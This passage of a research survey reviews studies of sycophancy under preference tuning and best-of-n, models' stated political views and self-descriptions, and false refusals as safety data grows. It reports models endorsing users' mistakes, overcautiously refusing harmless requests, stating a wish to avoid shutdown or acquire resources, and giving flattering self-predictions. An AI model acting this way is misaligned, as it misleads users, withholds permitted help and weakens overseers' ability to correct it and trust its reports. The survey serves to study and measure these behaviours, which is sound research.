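Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often from other models, so these results suggest that it might forget more than methods that generate new ones. In the closest test, Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO, to train a model on pairs of right and wrong chemistry answers from outside the model. The model forgot about as much as it did with SFT. But SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, and the pairs reflected correctness, not human preferences. Huang and colleagues did train with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, for ten epochs, and general knowledge fell much less than trivia accuracy.

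## Sycophancy under more training and larger best-of-n

Most tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge give the model a question without indicating what the user believes. Real users often add a guess, an opinion or a piece of their own work. A sycophantic model endorses these even when they are wrong, sometimes on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

### Forms of sycophancy

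Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for four kinds of sycophancy. In the test for one kind, yielding to pushback, the user replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%.

Assistants also followed answers that the user suggested in the question. Adding a wrong guess, followed by "but I'm really not sure", reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Their feedback also shifted towards the user's stated opinion. Claude 2 praised an explanation of why the sun looks white from space when the user claimed to like it, but called it flawed when the user claimed to dislike it. Finally, the assistants repeated users' mistakes. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it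 under that poet's name, although they could identify the real author when asked.

Other researchers measure how often a model echoes the user's opinions. In these tests, the user describes their background and political or philosophical views, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Social sycophancy means flattering the user's self-image, for example by telling someone they behaved well in a quarrel when most readers of an online forum thought they hadn't.

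### What people's choices reward

Human preferences explain part of this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dialogue preference data on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

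Six percentage points can matter a great deal under strong optimization. If agreement alone raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 11, which would raise agreement from 20% of answers to 74%. But when the user is wrong, the agreeing answer is also less truthful, so the preference for agreement conflicts with the preference for truth, and tuning could make sycophancy either more or less common.

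### The first curves

Sharma and colleagues measured three forms of sycophancy, not including pushback, at increasing optimization strengths. For best-of-n, they sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They then used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 32. For reinforcement learning, they tested checkpoints from the training of Claude 2 and of a 52-billion-parameter model trained with a different reward model.

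| Form | Best-of-n, up to n = 32 | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | No fall reported | Rose | Rose |
| Following a suggested answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Repeating a mistake | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only biased feedback rose in both reinforcement learning runs. Repeating a mistake became less common under best-of-n but more common in the training of Claude 2, even though both used the same reward model. Best-of-n selects among answers to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning trains on other prompts and changes the answers to the test prompts through the shared weights. The two experiments also started from different models, and best-of-32 moves at most 2.5 nats from its reference model, so reinforcement learning may have moved much further. The results don't show which of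 these differences explain the opposite trends.

All three forms were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to them.

Sharma and colleagues made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model with the same weights by adding a short exchange before each conversation. In it, the user asks for honest answers that aren't swayed by the user's own mistakes, and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n consistently gave less sycophantic answers with this version than with the ordinary one. So even when sycophancy falls as n grows, the reward model may still be biased towards agreement. The starting model may just have been more sycophantic than the answers the reward model scores highest.

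The same pattern appeared at a much larger n. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and prompted a model to agree with them persuasively. Best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model made the answers more truthful, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic at n = 4,096. A perfect selector would have left about 25% sycophantic, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The reward model selected a truthful answer in only about a third of the hard cases that had one.

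The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

### Prompts that move in opposite directions

A reward model may score agreement higher on one prompt and correction higher on another. Shapira and colleagues tested how often each happens, using questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 using open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

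On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers separated these prompts from the rest and applied best-of-n to ordinary answers from a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell on the others. The covariance identity predicts this split for weak optimization, and the results from a second model show that the prediction doesn't depend on one model's answers.

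The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the split. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced differences in style as well as in agreement, and a reward model could have responded to the style. In some of their prompts, the user also suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake.

Sycophancy can rise on some prompts and fall on others, leaving the average almost unchanged. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts. If best-of-n raises the agreement rate to 60% on those prompts and lowers it to 15% on the rest, the overall rate is 31%. A developer who plotted only the average would miss that sycophancy had doubled on about a third of the prompts.

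Whether the average rises or falls also depends on the model's starting rate. If very strong selection made the model always agree on the first group and never on the second, the overall rate would end at 35%. The same reward model would therefore raise sycophancy in a model that started at 20% and lower it in one that started at 50%.

Shapira and colleagues also compared an SFT model with a version trained further with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, but this comparison covers only one optimization strength.

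### Sycophancy at each stage of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference tuning is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open model families whose developers had published checkpoints from every training stage. In the first test, on pushback, users disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second test measured agreement with opinions, where 50% is neutral, and the third measured social sycophancy. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

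| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
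| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average change over all nine was about 0.3 points.

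The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much sycophancy was in place before preference tuning, because it is measured from zero rather than from neutral. Tülu 3's opinion score was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above after DPO, so by this measure pre-training and SFT together accounted for 83% of the level after DPO. The increase from DPO came mainly from philosophy questions, on which SFT had barely changed the model's answers.

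The largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's opinion score. It came during the model's final stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards rather than preference tuning.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about equally per example, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

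This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of DPO, which learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers rather than from their average. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than the rejected ones. Larger, preference-tuned models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy that appears during SFT may come from those models' preference tuning. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule this out.

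### Influence and firmness

A model that rarely changes its answer may be resistant to the user's influence or simply very confident. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two on multiple-choice questions. They define the model's lead as

lead = ln[p(own answer) / p(suggested answer)]

and the push as the amount by which the user's suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

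For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 20% has a lead of 1.25, so a push of 2 makes it switch. A second model with probabilities of 97% and 2% has a lead of 3.9, so the same push doesn't change its answer. A researcher who counted only changed answers would call the second model less sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five open model lineages, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead two to 20 times larger, depending on the model and dataset. When the suggestion came with the question, the post-trained models changed fewer answers than their pre-trained versions, but the suggestion didn't push them any less.

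Rising confidence could distort a curve of sycophancy against optimization strength in the same way. In Huang and colleagues' ten-epoch DPO run, the model apparently became more confident as training continued. Such a model could change a smaller share of its answers with each epoch even if the user's influence on it stayed the same or grew.

The result was different when the user objected after the model had answered, without offering a reason or an alternative. The pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers, while post-trained models gave theirs up more often, even when they had held them just as firmly.

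If the user instead replied with a different answer, the post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the original question. Even firm answers often changed. All the post-trained OLMo-2 models switched on every question in the fifth where their lead was largest. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the main exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

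### How far the findings conflict

Differences in the wording of the pushback probably explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two stage-by-stage studies about pre-trained models. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, the pre-trained model behind Tülu 3, gave up correct answers 59% of the time after rebuttals such as "I think it's...", followed by reasons and citations. Yao and colleagues found that it mostly kept correct answers after a bare objection, but switched about half the time when the user named another answer.

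Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to yield to pushback and OLMo models more likely to yield. The two studies tested different generations of OLMo, but their agreement suggests that the effect of preference tuning on even a single form of sycophancy depends on the training recipe.

These mixed results are compatible with the best-of-n experiments. If a reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, preference tuning can strongly affect sycophancy on many prompts while barely changing the average. Yang and colleagues didn't divide their prompts by what the preference data favoured, so their averages don't test this explanation.

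They also don't show what stronger preference tuning would do, since each family provides only one strength of DPO or a similar method. There is fairly strong evidence that most of the sycophancy in these models was present before preference tuning, but it doesn't bound how much a longer run or a smaller β could add.

The remaining disagreement is about how often preference tuning makes sycophancy worse. Shapira and colleagues describe an increase as common, but Yang and colleagues found one in fewer than half of their comparisons. The models they compared have between three and eight billion parameters, while deployed assistants can be much larger and learn from different feedback.

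### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. If so, the update changed what the model was optimized for, not only how strongly. The incident is therefore evidence that preference signals can cause sycophancy in a major product, but it doesn't show how sycophancy grows when a fixed reward is optimized more strongly.

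Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that a reward model favours agreement most when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because they may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. A chatbot's users both write the prompts and judge the answers when they rate their own conversations, unlike independent labelers.

### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. With m₁ and m₀ again standing for the averages of exp(t·r) among the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers, the smallest penalty that cancels the increase in agreement is

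λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / t

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. The researchers prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. It changes the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct, but keeps the relative probabilities within each group.

The right penalty, λ, can depend on optimization strength. If rewards are normally distributed in both groups, λ equals the difference in mean reward plus t/2 times the difference in variance. If the mean reward of agreeing answers is 0.2 higher and their variance is 0.5 higher, the penalty should be 0.45 at t = 1 but 2.7 at t = 10. A penalty set during a light tuning run would then be far too small in a stronger one.

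The penalty also only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If a model already agrees with mistaken users 80% of the time after SFT, the penalty leaves that rate at 80%. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much compute, so the researchers suggest a single value that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Sycophancy could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others.

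The developer has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. Checking the belief requires a reliable source of correct answers, since penalizing all agreement would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. To detect endorsement, the developer could use a language model as a judge, train a small classifier or read the model's internal activations. All of these can miss subtle agreement, such as an answer that presents only the evidence for the user's claim without endorsing it.

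The penalty can fail under strong optimization if the detector misses even a small share of sycophantic answers. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers agree with a mistaken user, that each of them scores one point more than a correction, and that λ = 1. If the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, those keep their one-point advantage. The true share of agreeing answers under the ideal policy is then 23% at t = 1, 42% at t = 3 and 80% at t = 5. The share that the detector flags falls from 18% before tuning to 5% at t = 5, so a developer who used the same detector to monitor the model would think sycophancy was declining.

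Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman instead of testing the penalty themselves. In that experiment, subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. An imperfect detector is less of a problem under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning. In the example, best-of-16 could raise the share of missed answers from 2% to at most 32%, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

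## Stated views and self-descriptions

A language model also states opinions when the user hasn't expressed any. When asked about gun control or whether it minds being shut down, it usually gives some answer. Preference tuning can change that answer even if no rater compared replies to the question.

### How a preference for tone can change an opinion

Preference tuning can shift a model's stated views by rewarding a trait that correlates with them. Suppose a model supports a policy in half of its answers. Of the supporting answers, 60% have a warm tone, compared with 40% of the opposing ones, and raters give warm answers one extra point whichever position the answers take. Under the ideal policy, support rises to 55% at a tilt strength of t = 1 and 59% at t = 3. It can't pass 60%, because by then nearly every answer is warm. A shift in opinion that comes only through tone therefore levels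 off. If the reward also favoured the position, support would keep rising.

Preference tuning may also change self-descriptions indirectly, because a model's behaviors share the same weights. Raters reward answers that sound like a helpful assistant, and a model trained to sound like one may reply that being shut down would stop it from helping. This explanation is plausible but hard to test directly. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a related experiment by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models also began to express sadness about shutdown and a desire for autonomy, neither of which appeared explicitly in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The experiment didn't use preference tuning, but it suggests that training a model to describe itself in one way can change how it describes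 itself in others.

### More RLHF steps and larger models

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF, up to 1,000 steps. To cover far more traits than people could easily write questions for, they had language models write the tests. For each trait, a model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree with and statements that person would reject. A preference model helped select the statements that best fit their labels. The researchers then asked each tested model whether each statement was something it would say.

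The project produced 154 datasets. Human workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Their check confirms that a statement expresses the intended trait, but not that a model endorsing it will act accordingly.

More RLHF made the models state stronger political views, including on gun rights and immigration, and a greater wish to avoid being shut down. Increasing model size instead made them more likely to state a wish to acquire resources and preserve their current goals, and to repeat the user's opinion.

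Models repeated the user's opinion at a similar rate at every number of RLHF steps, including zero. The largest models matched the user's view in more than 90% of answers to questions about philosophy and language research. That left little room for a further rise, so the similar rates are weak evidence that RLHF puts no pressure on a model to agree. The preference models did favour answers that agreed with the user.

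### Whose opinions a tuned model reflects

Perez and colleagues' tests show which way models' answers move, but they don't compare those answers with people's opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared each model's probabilities for the answer letters with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

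The score for a question with N ordered options is

1 − W/(N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of places along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares a pre-trained OpenAI model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
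|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was closest to liberals, but it was further from them than the pre-trained model had been. It had moved away from every group, and had moved furthest from the most conservative one. It also matched people with high incomes better than people with low incomes, the reverse of davinci.

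Much of the general decline probably comes from the tuned model's certainty. On most questions, it put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates more than the spread of their views. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

The score heavily penalizes a model for putting nearly all its probability on one answer. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of four options and 40% choose the last. A model that always picks the first scores 0.6, while one that spreads its probability evenly over all four scores 0.8. A pre-trained model can therefore look more representative just because it spreads its probability more evenly.

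The lean also varied by topic and developer. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion, and a tuned model from AI21 Labs resembled that company's pre-trained models. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the labelers described in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They caution that OpenAI may have used other labelers for its products. The study compares released models, so it can't show how the lean developed during training.

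### Political lean in reward models

A political lean in the reward model could be one source of these shifts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

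To test whether the raters' politics had caused the left lean, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia model and four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by language models. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and they removed that part. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still favoured the left-leaning statements. The lean usually grew with model size.

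Fulay and colleagues suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones might share a stylistic feature, such as more negations. A simple model given only sequences of up to three words reproduced the political lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, but its results showed no clear relationship to the lean on the other three datasets. The cause remains unknown, but it may be associations from pre-training, since the lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions and reversed on taxes.

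As with agreement, strong optimization could magnify a small political lean in the reward. But the researchers scored isolated statements and didn't train any policies. Real answers to political questions also often take no side. The size of a reward model's lean therefore doesn't predict how far a policy's stated views will move.

### Stances across open checkpoints

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at regular intervals during training. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

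SFT on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and most of a sample of those were refusals, so some of the model's neutrality is unwillingness to answer. SFT on another dataset, Alpaca, instead made the same model more supportive of immigration.

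The researchers then ran three epochs of PPO, DPO or SimPO on two standard preference datasets. They describe the changes as minimal, which fits most of their results. With one dataset, however, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, almost entirely replacing neutral answers. Most of the change came in the first 40% of training, after which the curves stayed roughly level.

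In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and trained the Llama model to prefer one side or the other. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers taking the preferred side.

| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
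|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

DPO can overturn the views that SFT establishes. The researchers argue that it only partly does so when the preferred side was rare to begin with, but on abortion and climate action the larger shift was towards opposition. They attribute the differences between methods to the training objectives. The learning rate is another likely cause, because it was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO.

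With PPO, a smaller β allowed larger changes in the model's views, as expected. With DPO, the paper reports that a smaller β kept the model closer to its starting views, the opposite of what the ideal policy implies. That conflict needs to be resolved before anyone uses the DPO results to show how changes in views grow with optimization strength.

The content of the preference pairs seems to matter in larger models too. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a bias towards harmless options in two 32-billion-parameter models from the OLMo 3 family. In the Instruct model, the bias was flat through SFT and jumped at DPO, which used pairs of chat answers. In the Think model, where the DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, the bias stayed near the pre-trained level throughout. Because the jump is a difference between two training stages, it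 doesn't show whether the bias rose suddenly or gradually during DPO.

Political stances in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 were more consistent across training stages. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested the model at four stages on 239 statements from European voting guides. Its stances leaned broadly left at every stage and differed only in strength. Across eight policy issues, they correlated with the stances in the training documents at 0.91 or more, even before post-training.

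These correlations can't show how much tuning strengthened the views, because doubling every stance would leave them unchanged. They also can't show which stage was responsible, since all the training datasets lean the same way. But they make it unlikely that preference tuning created this model's political direction. OpenAI's older models may have developed differently, as davinci showed no clear lean towards liberals or conservatives.

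### Disposition, character or wording

Researchers disagree about what these answers measure. They could reflect a stable disposition, a character that the model imitates in some contexts, or little more than the wording of the question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the last possibility in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, which asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions, with no neutral option.

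When the prompt didn't require a choice, all ten models often failed to choose, and four never chose. In a sample of these replies, 95% included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. Requiring an answer therefore produced views that the models didn't normally state.

Rewording the question also changed the models' answers. Replacing "opinion" with "view" or a similar word made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 propositions and a Mistral model on 14. Their overall scores shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test in 2020, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart.

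GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them when asked to write something like a blog post. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. A test can cancel such a tendency by including equal numbers of statements for and against a position. Röttger and colleagues describe the models as something between a stable persona and a mixture of many characters, and recommend tests that resemble actual use.

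A model's political views can be stable in one kind of test but not in another. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models played through political scenarios in four stages, and none shifted by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. But the political lean of OLMo 3 7B depends heavily on the user's politics. In Yang and colleagues' opinion tests, which build on those of Perez and colleagues, its agreement with the user's politics rose from 63% after pre-training to 93% by the end of training. So the same model can express left-leaning views by default and conservative views to a conservative user. To plot a dose-response curve, researchers need to ask every checkpoint the same questions in many wordings, with and without a stated user opinion.

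The evidence for a trained character is stronger for self-descriptions. Šekrst (2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*) traced statements about consciousness through small Pythia and OLMo 2 models and their training data. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the SFT conversations. SFT made the models speak as an AI by default, and preference tuning then suppressed their remaining claims to be conscious. Perez and colleagues, however, had found that RLHF models endorsed such claims more strongly, so the direction of the effect depends on what developers train for.

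When Šekrst removed the chat template, her tuned models largely reverted to their pre-trained behaviour, and their answers changed more than they did with any rewording. She concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about a model's inner states than a trained claim. Her models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep the same self-description in more contexts.

Comparing models' self-descriptions with their behaviour is a more demanding test. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models' self-reported traits more stable, but that the models didn't reliably act in line with those traits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would show behaviours such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and compared the answers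 with measured rates.

The models' self-predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (0.04) when the models saw only a description of the situation. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models' answers about themselves seem to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

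What a model says about shutdown is therefore poor evidence of whether it would resist. Training can't easily fix this. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour in narrow areas, but the training also changed it, so the models were partly describing their earlier versions.

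## False refusals and the amount of safety data

Researchers can measure false refusals more directly than self-descriptions, by sending a model harmless requests and counting how many it declines. Most of these experiments vary the number or share of safety examples in the training data, which are usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers often add these examples during SFT, so much of the evidence concerns that stage rather than preference tuning.

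### Why models refuse harmless requests

A model can learn to refuse requests because they contain certain words, even when the intent is harmless. Suppose that 20 of 20,000 general training examples use the word "kill" harmlessly, as in killing weeds, and that one in ten safety examples uses it in a harmful request. With 100 safety examples, the training data answers a third of the requests containing the word with a refusal (10 of 30). With 500 the share is 71%, and with 2,000 it is 91%. A model that relied on the word alone would refuse questions about killing weeds increasingly often as safety examples were added, but its answers to requests without such words wouldn't change.

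Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose that refusing earns zero points and answering earns one, with w points deducted if the request is harmful. If the reward model gives a request probability p of being harmful, answering earns 1 − w·p on average, so refusing scores higher when p is above 1/w. Raising w from 2 to 10 lowers this threshold from 50% to 10%. The policy then also learns to refuse every harmless request that the reward model rates between 10% and 50% likely to be harmful.

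*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. The developer still has to decide how to combine the two scores.

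### Two tests for false refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), while others involve violence in a video game, historical events or a fictional character's private details. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts with as few changes as possible, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. Without these, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

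Annotators sorted the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, without judging their accuracy. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to do it. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Measuring how false refusals change with the amount of safety data therefore requires using the same system prompt throughout.

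*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of false refusals, which it defines as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer exists. The researchers had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that other models might refuse. Three other language models voted on whether the results were harmless. The test has 600 harmful prompts and 80,000 harmless ones, including a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. The researchers detected refusals by keyword in the full set and with GPT-4 in the hard subset.

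Some refusals in the hard subset may be justified. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote could be harmful. In 80,000 prompts, that would be about 1,400 harmful prompts, which is more than the whole hard subset. Harmful prompts would also tend to end up in that subset, because it consists of prompts that several models refused.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The comparison is between finished products from different developers, so it doesn't show what happens when one developer adds safety data. Newer models typically had fewer false refusals than their predecessors, although later versions of GPT-3.5 also refused fewer harmful prompts.

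### The Llama 2 sweep

Meta fine-tuned models on a fixed set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. *Llama 2* places this experiment in the RLHF stage, but the recipe it describes, two epochs of fine-tuning from the pre-trained model, is the one for SFT.

As the safety data increased, the average safety score on risky prompts rose substantially and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. False refusals rose from one case (0.006%) to eight (0.05%) on the ordinary helpfulness prompts. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack" (a sweet), the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%.

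The helpfulness score could stay stable while false refusals rose because the helpfulness prompts contain so few borderline requests. If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1, eight refusals among roughly 16,000 prompts can lower the average by at most 0.0005. A developer who tracked only average helpfulness would have missed the rise in false refusals.

Answers to individual prompts can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly, as with the riddle in Gao and colleagues' experiment. In one example Meta chose as an illustration, a user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The model supplied them when trained with up to 10% of the safety data. With 25%, it refused and then offered milder jokes, and with 50% it offered none. In another example, a user asked about going out for pizza. The model gave a friendly answer with 50% of the data and refused with 100%.

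### A few hundred examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used much less data. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model on 20,000 general instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. When fine-tuned without safety examples, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. False refusals became more common as the researchers added examples. At 2,000, the largest amount they tried, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so small differences in the false refusal rate between one amount of safety data and the next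 could easily be due to chance.

Scores on three general language tests barely changed with any amount of safety data, so this experiment showed no sign of the regressions that preference tuning can cause on unrelated tasks. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected the model less against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions, so the number of examples is only a partial measure of the strength of the safety training.

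Developers can choose among data mixes by measuring both unsafe answers and false refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares mixes by their violation rate (the share of answers that are unsafe) and their false refusal rate.

### How the wording of refusals changes the curve

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) provide more detailed curves for four newer open models. They fine-tuned the pre-trained versions on 1,024 general examples and between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. The safety examples had one of three kinds of answer: a bare refusal, an explanation of the harm with no refusal phrase, or a refusal followed by an explanation.

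The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the models refused, on XSTest and a similar test. Each cell gives the rates with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples.

| Model | Refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54, 68, 75, 82 | 60, 63, 64, 66 | 35, 29, 33, 34 |
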